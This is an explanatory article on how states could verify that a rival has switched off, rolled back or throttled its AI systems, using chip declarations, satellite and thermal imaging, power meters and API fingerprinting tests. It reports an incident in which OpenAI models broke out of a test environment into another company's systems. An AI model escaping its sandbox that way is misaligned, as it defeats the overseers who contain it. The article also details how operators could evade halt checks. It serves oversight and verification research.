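# Verifying that a rival has switched off or throttled its AI systems

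## What counts as switching an AI system off?

Verifying an AI halt means checking from outside whether a state or company has stopped running an AI system, as it claims. A halt can be total or cover only stated uses, such as sales to the public. The side that says it has halted is the inspected party, and the side that checks is the verifier. Researchers take much of this vocabulary from arms control, where rival states have inspected each other's missiles and nuclear sites for decades. Unlike a missile, an AI system has a file as its essential part, which makes "off" hard to define.

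The question became practical in 2026. On 6 December Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the American AI industry should not pause alone but should join "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that he thought the chances very low, particularly of keeping such a pause in place for long. He saw the gain as at least an extra year or two for safety research, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Relations were already poor. In September he had published an essay that called for a slowdown and also asked Washington to keep powerful chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported the hostile official reply.

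Many people who build AI systems want verification tools developed before they are needed. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures by the time thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it does not ask anyone to slow down now. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs want a neutral party to verify that a slowdown is happening. Anthropic had already written in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that it expects that it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so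 too.

Amodei and the letter's signatories were talking about developing new models. A halt in use concerns a model that is already running, and a government frightened by such a model would also want assurance that its rival had stopped using its own.

### How a deployed model runs

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. The file does nothing until someone loads it into the memory of AI chips, which are processors, such as GPUs, built for the calculations that AI models need. Data centers hold thousands of these chips. When a customer types a question into an app, the app sends it over the internet to the API, the interface through which outside software reaches a model. Servers behind the API pass the text to a group of chips holding a copy of the weights. The chips compute an answer piece by piece, and the answer goes back to the customer. Engineers call this inference,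 as opposed to training, the much longer computation that produces the weights.

A busy service runs many copies of the same weights at once, often in several places. Developers also run models for their own staff and projects, sometimes models they never release, and this internal use doesn't need a public API.

An operator can switch off an AI system by making the API refuse requests, unloading the model's weights from the chips, cutting the power or deleting the file that stores the weights. The model stays loaded on the chips if the API only refuses requests, and the file remains on disk after the power is cut.

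Shutting down an AI system is harder to verify than accounting for a reactor's fuel, because model weights can be copied. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept checks on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, according to the safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022), the international nuclear inspectorate. Inspectors can keep accounts of this material because whatever leaves one store has to turn up somewhere else. Copying weights leaves the original unchanged, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. An inspector who watches an operator delete one file doesn't learn from that whether other copies remain.

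Inspections of a reactor continue after it closes. According to *Knowledge Transfer and Training in Safeguards for Decommissioned Nuclear Facilities*, a project report for fiscal year 2022, the inspection effort falls as nuclear material and essential equipment leave the site. After an AI halt, by contrast, the chips would probably stay because they are valuable for other work, and removing equipment from the site could not show that every copy of the weights was gone.

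However, even a reactor's operating status is hard to confirm without access to the site. The IAEA has reported that its inspectors had not entered North Korea's Yongbyon site since April 2009. In September 2022, its director general wrote, in a passage quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, that without access the agency could not confirm the operational status of the country's nuclear facilities.

### Six kinds of halt

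A claim to have switched an AI system off can mean at least six things. From least to most strict, they are throttling the service, rolling the system back, withdrawing the public product, ending internal use, powering down the chips, and dismantling the hardware or deleting the weights.

Throttling lets a system run at reduced volume, speed or capability. A developer might cap the number of requests per customer, or remove a model's ability to operate other software. The verifier has to show that total use across every customer and internal team stays under an agreed ceiling. To do this, the verifier needs a way to measure use and a baseline from before the halt. A slow public service proves little by itself, because services slow down for ordinary reasons and a developer can move chips from customers to its own researchers.

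Rollback replaces the model in service with an earlier or weaker one. The service stays up and looks much the same, so the verifier has to show which model is answering, and for whom. Product names are a poor guide because one name can cover two models. When Anthropic brought its Fable 5 model back into service in July 2026 after a suspension, it announced that some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would fall back to another model, Opus 4.8 (RANE, 2026). A verifier of a rollback would have to rule out the reverse, in which most requests go to the old model but a favored few still reach the new one.

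The suspension is a good example of a withdrawn public product. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer, while its other models stayed available. Anyone with an account could confirm this, but a verifier would also have to show that no customer kept a private route to the model, such as a government contract or a copy hosted by a cloud company. The order, as Anthropic described it, did not bar American employees from using the models. The withdrawal was also easy to reverse. Fortune (2026) reported that global access was restored about two weeks after the controls began.

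To show that internal use has ended, the verifier has to establish that no employee or automated process inside the company runs the model. Outsiders cannot check this by trying the product. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. In its disclosure about the incident, which Nolan quotes, OpenAI said that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". That may well be accurate, but the public had only the company's word for it, and anyone who holds the key can still recover an encrypted model.

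Powering down the chips is a cruder measure but in one respect easier to check, because a chip without power computes nothing and the verifier need not rely on the owner's claims about software. The verifier still has to show that the chips are off, that they stay off between visits, and that they are all the chips that matter. Powering down a data center also stops its harmless work along with the feared model, which gives the inspected party a strong reason to prefer a milder kind of halt.

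The last kind permanently removes an ingredient, either the hardware or the weights. Inspectors can verify that hardware has been dismantled much as they verify the destruction of missiles, by counting the chips, watching them being crushed and then looking out for replacements. Deleting weights has no equivalent in arms control, because the verifier would have to show that no copy survives on any disk anywhere, and inspection can only provide evidence about the places inspected. An agreement that relied on deletion would need some other check on the chips that could run a hidden copy, which would also reduce the time needed to bring the system back.

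A stricter halt is not always harder to verify. Under the milder kinds, the chips keep running and the verifier has to find out what they are running. Powering down a known site removes that problem, but deletion is harder to verify than either.

### Declared and undeclared compute

Verifying any kind of halt requires two checks, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out most clearly in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The inspected party first declares which large groups of AI chips it owns and what work they do. The verifier then has to check that the declared work complies with the rules and that no undeclared chips or workloads exist. If both hold, everything the party runs is compliant.

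Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips at four sites and reports that all of them now run models other than the halted one. The company could still be violating the halt in four ways. The report could be false, with the halted model running under a permitted model's name. The report could be true but still describe a violation, for instance if the "other" model is the halted one after a little extra training. The chips could also do unreported work between declared jobs. Finally, the company could be running the halted model at a fifth site that it didn't declare.

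Baker and colleagues argue for counting chips because the alternatives are worse. Electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space to find. Model weights on a disk are hard to find for the same reason.

Baker and colleagues treat the whole system as roughly as good as its weakest part, because a cheat needs only one gap. Suppose the verifier would catch a false report, a disguised model or an unreported job nine times in ten, but a hidden site only two times in ten. A sensible cheat would build the hidden site, so the real chance of detection is about 20 percent. The rule is approximate because it leaves out the cheat who breaks the rules slightly in several places at once. For that case, they suggest setting each separate threshold lower than the overall one. They also describe six layers of verification, from features built into chips to national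 intelligence work, each meant to cover both halves.

### Misses and false alarms

No check of this sort gives certainty. A verifier can fail to detect a violation (a miss) or report one that did not happen (a false alarm). With a given instrument, the verifier can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. For example, an inspector who treats every unexplained hour of chip activity as cheating will catch more violations but will also accuse people who were doing maintenance.

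Repeating a check makes a false accusation more likely and a prolonged miss less likely. If a monthly check has a 5 percent chance of wrongly accusing an honest party, the chance of at least one false accusation over a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. A monthly check that catches a running model only half the time would miss it six months in a row only once in 64 times. Both calculations assume that each month's error is independent of the last. That is doubtful for misses, because a cheat who has found a way to evade the check will keep using it.

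A missed violation leaves the honest side with its systems off while its rival's are running. After a false alarm, one side wrongly accuses the other and may restart its own systems in response, ending a deal that both were keeping. The inspected party may also refuse a check. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation from a refusal, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach.

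### From training limits to a halt in use

Most published work on AI verification deals with limits on training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined three goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that test results belong to the right model. They used a cap on training computation as a stand-in because the field did not yet understand AI safety well enough to write better rules, and they acknowledged that later agreements might have to cover inference. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains that once dangerous systems exist, rules about training matter less and governance has to turn to inference. Baker and colleagues include halts among the rules their methods could support, but only for large-scale activity, which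 they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

Some methods for verifying limits on training also work for inference. A verifier can rerun a sample of declared inference to see whether the results match, much as it would with declared training. Other methods fail, and one fails completely. Scher and Thiergart think well of a scheme that gives a group of chips, say 128, fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text answers but not the heavy traffic needed to train across many such groups. The scheme is promising for a training limit because it lets inference continue, so a verifier can't use it to learn whether a particular model is still in use.

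The verifier also has to prove something different. A training limit is meant to prevent a new model from being created, whereas a halt in use applies to weights that already exist, perhaps in several copies, on chips that may lawfully be running other models. Scher and Thiergart say inference is difficult to monitor because the verifier has to know about every copy. They see promise in using strong security to keep the weights inside one data center and monitoring that data center closely. The security would have to be in place before any copy left the data center.

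Verifying that a system is off also leaves less room for error than verifying a training limit, which only requires showing that the unexplained chip time is too little for a large run. If a verifier can account for 98 percent of the work at a site with 10,000 chips, the missing 2 percent equals 200 chips running full time. That is far fewer than the thousands Baker and colleagues have in mind for a large run, but more than the 128 chips that can serve text efficiently in Scher and Thiergart's example. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale use outside their scope, partly because checking it would intrude on much smaller computers, but they concede that a frontier model may not need to run at scale to be dangerous.

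## What can satellites and the power grid show?

A state doesn't need a rival's permission to start checking whether the rival's data center is running. Arms-control specialists call this kind of remote monitoring, by satellite or by collecting signals, national technical means. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite imaging and energy monitoring among the national technical means that could support an AI agreement by detecting secret data centers and unauthorized training runs. Verifying a halt at a declared site is a narrower problem, because the verifier knows where the building is and only has to learn whether the chips inside have stopped.

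Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to remove or the chips fail. An outsider can therefore look for signs that a data center is running in the power it draws or the heat it gives off.

### Cooling equipment

The cooling equipment of a large AI data center usually stands outdoors, on the roof or beside the walls, in rows of metal boxes with fans on top. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates a site's power from images of these boxes. Its analysts buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, sharp enough to count the fans. They use the number and size of the fans, along with manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products, to estimate how much heat one unit can remove. They then multiply by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat that doesn't come from the computers. This gives the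 site's IT power, the most its computing equipment can draw. Multiplying that by 1.2 to 1.4 gives the figure for the whole site. At a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers of two fans each, the method gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly what a permit stated.

Most estimates are rougher than that. The specifications would allow a true value anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with other figures, they came to between 77 and 118 percent of those figures, although it had partly tuned the model on them. It expects an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time, so a site it puts at 1,000 MW probably lies between about 700 and 1,400 MW. Mistaking one kind of cooler for another can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was impossible for its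 size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method also works abroad. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW of IT power.

All these numbers describe how much power a site could draw. A chiller that has been off for a month looks much like one running at full capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that an analyst can count cooling towers but can't determine how fast their fans turn. According to the report, ordinary satellite pictures are better suited to tracking construction than operations.

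Satellite images can sometimes show whether a data center's cooling fans are turning. Many satellites record the different colors of an image a fraction of a second apart, so a moving object leaves colored fringes. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats fringes on many fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* reports fringes on only a few fans and still counts none of that site as operating. Fans may be turning to cool something or because someone is testing them.

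Water vapor is another clue to whether a data center is running. Cooling towers work by evaporation, and on a cold, damp day a working tower sends up a white plume that a satellite can photograph. A missing plume is only weak evidence of a shutdown, because plumes aren't visible in warm, dry air and air-cooled chillers never produce them.

Almost anyone can get satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists puts prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are free and arrive every few days, but their ten-meter pixels can show a new building and are too coarse to show a cooling fan. Commercial satellites pass over often enough that a buyer can nearly always get a recent image, unless the site is persistently cloudy.

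### Heat from orbit and from drones

Thermal infrared cameras give more direct evidence of whether AI systems are running, because they record how warm a surface is. Until recently, the images on sale were too coarse. SatVu's *High resolution thermal data from space* puts the resolution of the American Landsat satellites at around 100 meters, so a whole data hall covers only a few pixels. SatVu, a British company, sells thermal images from its own HotSat satellites. ESA, the European Space Agency, lists the first HotSat's resolution as 3.5 meters looking straight down and 6.8 meters at a steep angle, and says the satellite returns to the same place every one to two days at the latitude of Beijing or New York. Its sensor can detect temperature differences of less than two degrees between surfaces, by day or night.

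The supply of commercial thermal satellite imagery is growing. HotSat-2 entered commercial service in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026), and in December SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported the first pictures from a third satellite. A competitor, Hydrosat (2026), plans a constellation that would cover the Earth daily for governments, businesses and researchers. It is also developing high-resolution thermal imaging for states that want to run their own intelligence missions, according to Faleti's *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (2026).

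Thermal images have already recorded industrial shutdowns. SatVu's *High res, high confidence, real world thermal intelligence* describes a series of images of a steelworks in Dunkirk that showed when work stopped and resumed. The company also followed a new reactor at Yongbyon, the North Korean site whose status international inspectors could not confirm without access. The closest example to seeing a facility throttled from space is India's Jamnagar refinery. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* reports that SatVu released images in May 2026 that, by the company's own account, showed the refinery running at reduced capacity.

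There is little published evidence on thermal imaging of data centers. SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining center in Rockdale, Texas, in which the cooling systems and substations stand out. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* gives the site's consumption as 700 megawatts, so its heat was easy to detect. SatVu also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the imagery. Estimating megawatts from even a clear thermal image is difficult because sun, wind and air temperature all change how warm a surface looks. The Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of working data centers as a subject for future research.

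Drones give much sharper thermal pictures than satellites. SynMax, an American firm that tracks energy projects for traders, offers its clients drone flights for about $1,000. The firm's *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live* (2026) describes a flight that found a data hall in Oklahoma giving off heat while industry listings still showed it as under construction. But a drone has to fly close to the building, so a foreign verifier would need the host state's consent.

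Even a sharp thermal image can make a running data hall look idle. On 20 August 2026 SynMax flew over two neighboring halls at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, both of which Microsoft had declared operational. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) reports that parts of the first hall's cooling array were warm and parts were near air temperature, which the firm read as partial load. The second hall showed no strong heat signal, although it was running if Microsoft's statement was accurate. SynMax attributed this to the hall's cooling units, which sit along the side of the building and leave little for an overhead camera to record.

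### A dispute in New Jersey

Experts have disagreed about whether a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, was on. The site belongs to the cloud company Nebius and probably serves Microsoft. SemiAnalysis tracked its first building by satellite. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimated that the first 25 MW was in place around October 2025 and the full 50 MW in January or February 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) also judged the building operational from early 2026, partly because an April image showed about 30 chillers, enough for 50 MW.

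SynMax flew over the same building with a thermal camera on 9 March and 3 June and found it cold both times. SynMax's *Still Cold* (2026) called the absence of heat "a definitive finding, not a marginal one" and said that every model counting the capacity as live was wrong. But SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report* (2026) describes a later flight, on 25 June, that found sections of the rooftop cooling warm and roughly 25 of the site's 62 gas generators running.

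Reporters then added evidence from the ground. In August a thermal drone detected at least 45 of the generators running, according to Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'*. Based on maintenance logs, the first appeared to have started the previous October, and a couple nearby had complained of a constant hum since November.

Both sides may have been right about what they measured. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis relied largely on installed equipment, and a building can have all its chillers months before its chips run steadily. SynMax recorded heat on particular days. The generators may have been powering construction or tests in the winter, or the building may have drawn too little power to warm the roof. None of the published evidence settles what the chips were doing in the spring.

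A verifier who counts chillers will raise a false alarm by continuing to report a halted site as operational, while one who relies on a cold roof to confirm a shutdown may miss a site that is running lightly. It took months to get a clear reading of the Vineland building, even though it is in a country with public permits, local reporters and open airspace.

### Meters, generators and batteries

Electricity use is the most direct outside measure of a data center's activity. Satellite images usually show the substation beside the data center, which gives a rough idea of how much power is available to the site, though in hot countries and in China the substation is often inside a building. Meters measure how much power the site actually draws. Utilities typically read large customers' meters at least hourly, and each reading covers the whole site.

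The utility has the power readings, and the government that regulates it can get them, but outsiders see only what the utility chooses to publish. In May 2025, for example, the utility in Memphis announced that xAI's Colossus data center was receiving 150 MW and had asked for 150 more. That total of 300 MW was much more precise than Epoch AI's estimate from the site's cooling, which the Federation of American Scientists gives as about 200 to 500 MW. Public grid statistics normally cover a region, not a single customer. Wasil and colleagues note that a foreign state would have to obtain the grid data by espionage or get agreement to install its own measuring devices. They add that such coarse readings may reveal only large violations.

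A grid meter also misses power generated on site. Nearly 60 American data centers plan to build their own gas plants, according to research by the energy analysts Cleanview, cited by Floodlight. A site like Vineland could stop drawing power from the grid and keep running. But generators are hard to hide from the air. When xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines in Memphis, an aerial survey found 35. Heat provides a second check, because the chips warm the cooling system in the same way wherever their electricity comes from.

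Batteries can hide a change in a data center's power use only for a while. A battery that runs 300 MW of computing for four hours must then recharge with at least 1,200 MWh, so a verifier who adds up a week's consumption will still count that energy, provided the battery charges from the metered supply. Wasil and colleagues describe more thorough ways to evade detection, such as putting the data center inside a power plant, building it underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water.

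### What a reading of 300 megawatts means

Even if the verifier overcomes these problems and gets an accurate figure for a site's total power draw, it still has to work out how much computing that figure represents, and chips use power even when idle.

A hypothetical site draws 1,000 MW with every chip at full load and 250 MW with every chip on but idle, and its cooling rises and falls in proportion. The idle draw of one quarter of full load is an assumption, and real sites will differ. The operator says it has halted most of its work, and the meter reads 300 MW.

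If the operator has left all its servers on, idling uses 250 MW and the remaining 50 MW goes to work. Taking the whole site from idle to full load would add 750 MW, so 50 MW is enough to bring about 7 percent of the chips into full use. But the operator may have turned off every server it doesn't need. Nothing then goes on idling, and 300 MW runs 30 percent of the chips flat out. The reading fits either case and anything in between. If the meter could be wrong by 50 MW in either direction, the range grows:

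| True draw | Chips at full load if the rest are idle | Chips at full load if the rest are off |
|---|---|---|
| 250 MW | 0% | 25% |
| 300 MW | 7% | 30% |
| 350 MW | 13% | 35% |

The same reading could come from a site doing no work or from one with more than a third of its chips fully occupied.

A better figure for idle power would change only the lower estimate. With an idle share of 15 percent, the lower estimate for a 300 MW reading rises from 7 to about 18 percent. With 35 percent, keeping all the servers idle would take 350 MW, so some must be off. The upper estimate stays at 30 percent in every case because it assumes that no power goes to idle chips. A cautious verifier should work from that upper estimate, which is the reading divided by the site's full capacity.

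The verifier may be unsure of the site's capacity. If it estimates 1,000 MW from counting fans, and that estimate is accurate only to within a factor of 1.4, then even a perfect reading of 300 MW could mean that 21 to 42 percent of the chips are running at full load. The verifier also needs to know how much power the site drew before the halt. Epoch AI says that data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A 1,000 MW site would normally draw 600 to 800 MW, so comparing the 300 MW reading with its full capacity would exaggerate the fall.

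These percentages represent many chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW of IT power, or about 1,000 MW including cooling and other overhead, and computing power equal to about a million Nvidia H100 chips. At a site this size, 30 percent equals about 300,000 H100s, and the 50 MW measurement error alone could hide about 50,000.

### Whole sites and single models

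Outside evidence is strongest when an entire site shuts down. The fans stop, the cooling array drops to air temperature on a clear night, the generators go cold and the meter falls almost to zero. Each sign has different innocent explanations or blind spots, and an operator would find it hard to fake all the signs for weeks at a site of several hundred megawatts. A verifier could then be fairly confident that large-scale computing had stopped there. Small-scale computing is harder to rule out because lights, security and cooling pumps still need some power. If 10 MW of the draw at a 1,000 MW site remained unexplained, it could run the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s. Satellite images also arrive a day or more apart, so only a continuous meter can cover the time between them.

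Throttling is visible in heat and power data only if it leaves a large part of the site idle. The Jamnagar refinery looked cooler because it was processing less oil and its equipment had no other use. A data center that throttles one service can reassign the chips to another within minutes, so its heat output and power use stay about the same.

Outsiders have practically no way to see that a rival has withdrawn one model while running others, or has rolled back to an older one. During Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5, neither a thermal image nor a utility bill could have shown which of the company's models a given building was running. Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying chips' work by their power use would likely be difficult against a state that is trying to deceive. Power sensors on individual chips or racks would give finer data, but they require access to the building. Outsiders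 often don't know whose models a building runs, because AI companies rent computing from cloud providers under contracts that, as Epoch AI notes, are often secret.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six main layers of verification. Two rivals with no other way to verify compliance could still agree to a halt that satellites can confirm, in which they power down whole data center campuses and move all permitted work elsewhere. That would idle billions of dollars' worth of chips, and a rival could move a copy of its model weights along with the permitted work.

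## What can be learned by querying the service from outside?

Anyone with an account can query a rival's service and cheaply check whether a public product has gone, an older model has replaced a newer one, or the service has slowed down. Querying can detect a change of model because different models give different answers, whereas heat and power readings look the same whichever model a data center is running. The method covers only what the rival still offers to outsiders.

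### Does the service answer?

The simplest check is to open the app and send the API a request that names the halted model. If every account gets an error message, day after day, the public route has probably closed. But the tester's location can also cause the error. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that users in China, Russia and Iran cannot reach OpenAI's official API directly. A tester in Beijing would therefore get a refusal whether or not the model was running. A foreign verifier needs accounts that look like those of ordinary domestic customers.

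An answer doesn't prove that the named model is still running, either. On 29 January 2026, the cloud company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model, according to a changelog cited in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

Operators also publish status pages, and many APIs return a list of the models an account may use. Both are easy to check and archive, and a halted model that reappears on a list is a useful warning. But the operator controls what both show. A status page usually reports whether a service is up but not which model it runs, and a model list can omit models reserved for other customers.

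Traffic estimates come from third parties, so they are harder for the operator to edit. Some firms estimate website visits from samples of people's browsing. Companies that run part of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numerical addresses of servers, can count how often computers look up a given name. Both figures should fall sharply if a popular app shuts down completely, but neither measures how much anyone uses a model. Computers store DNS answers for a while, so a program that sends a million API requests may look up the address only a few times, and requests between two companies' servers don't appear in browsing samples. A rollback might not change the traffic at all.

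The verifier also has to query the other services that sell the model. Large cloud companies serve some developers' models from their own data centers, and if one kept answering after the developer had stopped, that would be strong evidence of an incomplete halt. Unofficial resellers are much less reliable evidence. Zhang and colleagues found 17 that sell access to leading models in restricted regions, and tested 24 model connections at three of them. Eleven connections failed an identity check, and three more gave answers unusually far from the official model's. Two of the resellers sold a model as GPT-5 that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem at ten commercial gateways, which pass requests on to many developers' models. At one of them,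 only 13 percent of the answers to GPT-5 requests looked like GPT-5's, compared with 97 percent on the official API. A reseller that still advertises a halted model therefore gives the verifier a reason to test it, but little evidence that the model is still running.

### Comparing two sets of answers

To confirm a rollback, the verifier has to identify the model that is answering, and asking it doesn't work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models a hidden instruction to call themselves Llama, and the models mostly did so. Even without the instruction, models gave only a family name and a developer, and direct questions about details such as their size got a reliable answer less than 5 percent of the time.

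Comparing answers word for word also fails, because a model's wording is partly random. Even when Cai and colleagues turned the randomness off and sent 100 prompts to several commercial services, no answer exactly matched the one from their own copy of the same model. Differences in chips and software were probably enough to change the text. Most fingerprinting methods instead rely on how often a model gives each possible answer, which is more stable.

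*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned the idea into a statistical test that later researchers use as a baseline. To check a rollback, the verifier would need a reference copy of the older model that the rival says it is now running. The test then works as follows.

1. The verifier chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens, the word pieces in which models read and write.
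2. It sends each prompt about ten times to the service and ten times to the reference copy, with the same settings. That gives 250 answers from each.
3. It scores how similar any two answers to the same prompt are, by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
4. It computes a distance: the average similarity between two reference answers, plus the average similarity between two service answers, minus twice the average similarity between one of each.
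5. It compares the distance with a threshold.

The distance is close to zero if both sets come from the same model, because service answers then resemble the reference answers as much as the reference answers resemble each other. Suppose the older model, asked to name a color, picks blue 80 percent of the time and red 20 percent, while the service now picks each half the time. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two service answers agree with probability 0.5, and a reference answer and a service answer also agree with probability 0.5. The distance is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

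Chance alone produces some distance. To find out how much, the verifier can mix all the answers, split them randomly into two piles, compute the distance again, and repeat this 1,000 times. The threshold is the distance that only 5 percent of these random splits exceed, so an honest service should fail about one test in twenty.

With ten answers per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77.4 percent of the time (the median across the changes tried). It caught every swap between unrelated models, but only 76 percent of swaps between Llama-3 8B and its successor, Llama-3.1 8B, which is the kind of swap a rollback involves. Gao and colleagues also audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 departed from the weights Meta had published.

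Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) wrote questions that bring out differences between models and trained a classifier to identify a model from its replies. Zhang and colleagues later tested this method, *LLMmap*, and the one by Gao and colleagues on six connections whose true models they knew. *LLMmap* raised false alarms 3 percent of the time and missed 5 percent of the substitutions. The test by Gao and colleagues raised false alarms 4.67 percent of the time and missed 18.67 percent.

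Modified models are harder to identify. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a rerun of *LLMmap*, which sent eight questions to each of 22 suspect models and ranked the right parent model first for only five. A rival that slightly retrained a halted model and renamed it might well get past such a check.

The verifier should compare the service's answers with those of both the halted model and its declared replacement, because matching the replacement is weak evidence if almost any model would pass the test. After an honest rollback to an older model, the answers should match that model's and differ clearly from the halted model's.

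### When nobody outside has a copy

Gao and colleagues could run a reference copy because Meta publishes the Llama weights. A verifier can't do this with a closed model, whose weights are private, and once the model has left service, outsiders can't query it for reference outputs instead. A verifier can get a reference copy of an open-weight model, but anyone else can run that model too, so one developer's halt means much less.

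The solution is to store answers before the halt. Gao and colleagues noted that an earlier sample from the same API can serve as the reference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed an audit around stored samples in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They asked each model five simple questions with a fixed set of options, such as letters, numbers or colors, and kept 1,000 answers to each question. Collecting these 5,000 answers cost between 6 and 96 cents per model for the four models they priced. A later audit needs 50 new answers to each question, or 250 in all, and costs less than 5 cents.

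The audit was tested on 16 models, with each one substituted in turn for each of the others. For the four models examined most closely, it was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time on average. The 16 included successive releases such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so a complete rollback to the previous version should be detectable in good conditions.

Even shorter answers can work. Brückner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, collected single-token answers from 165 models for less than $35 in total. When the threshold was set so that misses and false alarms were equally common, each happened 7.3 percent of the time with the full set of questions and 10.6 percent with about 120 queries. At those error rates, a government should repeat a failed test before making an accusation. But sampling is cheap enough that a government, or even a university, could archive answers from every important model.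 It would have to start early, because a rollback check needs answers from both the halted model and its predecessor, which may have left service long before the crisis.

Stored samples also go out of date when the operator changes the settings. Miao and colleagues repeated their audits after altering the settings but not the model. Minor changes, such as a neutral hidden instruction or a lower limit on answer length, produced false alarms in up to 31 percent of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Larger changes, such as a long added text or an instruction to prefer the last option, produced a false alarm in every audit of GPT-6 Sol. A company that honestly rolled back its model and rewrote its hidden instructions the same day could easily fail the audit. The two sides could agree to keep the settings fixed. Alternatively, the company could give the verifier a plain connection for testing, but the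 test would then cover only that connection.

### Partial rollbacks

A cheat who sends only a few requests to the halted model is harder to catch, because the tests quickly become weaker when two models' answers are mixed. Cai and colleagues tried Gao and colleagues' test on mixtures of answers from a large Llama model and its compressed version. When a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, the test did no better than chance.

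*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent attempt on this problem. The auditor needs the weights of the model that the provider claims to be running. The auditor scores each answer by how improbable its words are under that model, then adjusts for the provider's randomness setting, which moves all the scores together. Answers from a different model tend to stay improbable after the adjustment, so the auditor counts the answers that are still improbable and raises an alarm if there are more than honest providers would produce. In the four set-ups tested, the limit was between five and eight such answers out of 200.

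Mei and colleagues ran the method on 26 apparently honest commercial services, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. When a provider took 10 percent of its answers from another model, 200 requests were enough to detect this 99 percent of the time in the median case. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect, with a detection rate between 33 and 69 percent in three of the four settings and zero in the fourth. These experiments hid an old model behind a new one. A rival that only pretended to roll back to an older model would do the reverse, which may be easier or harder to detect.

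Older tests did worse under the same conditions. Mei and colleagues adapted the test by Gao and colleagues and the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), and calibrated both to tolerate the settings that honest providers use. With 200 requests, neither test detected any of the 10 percent substitutions the team tried. Many of the high detection rates in earlier work probably depend on knowing the provider's settings.

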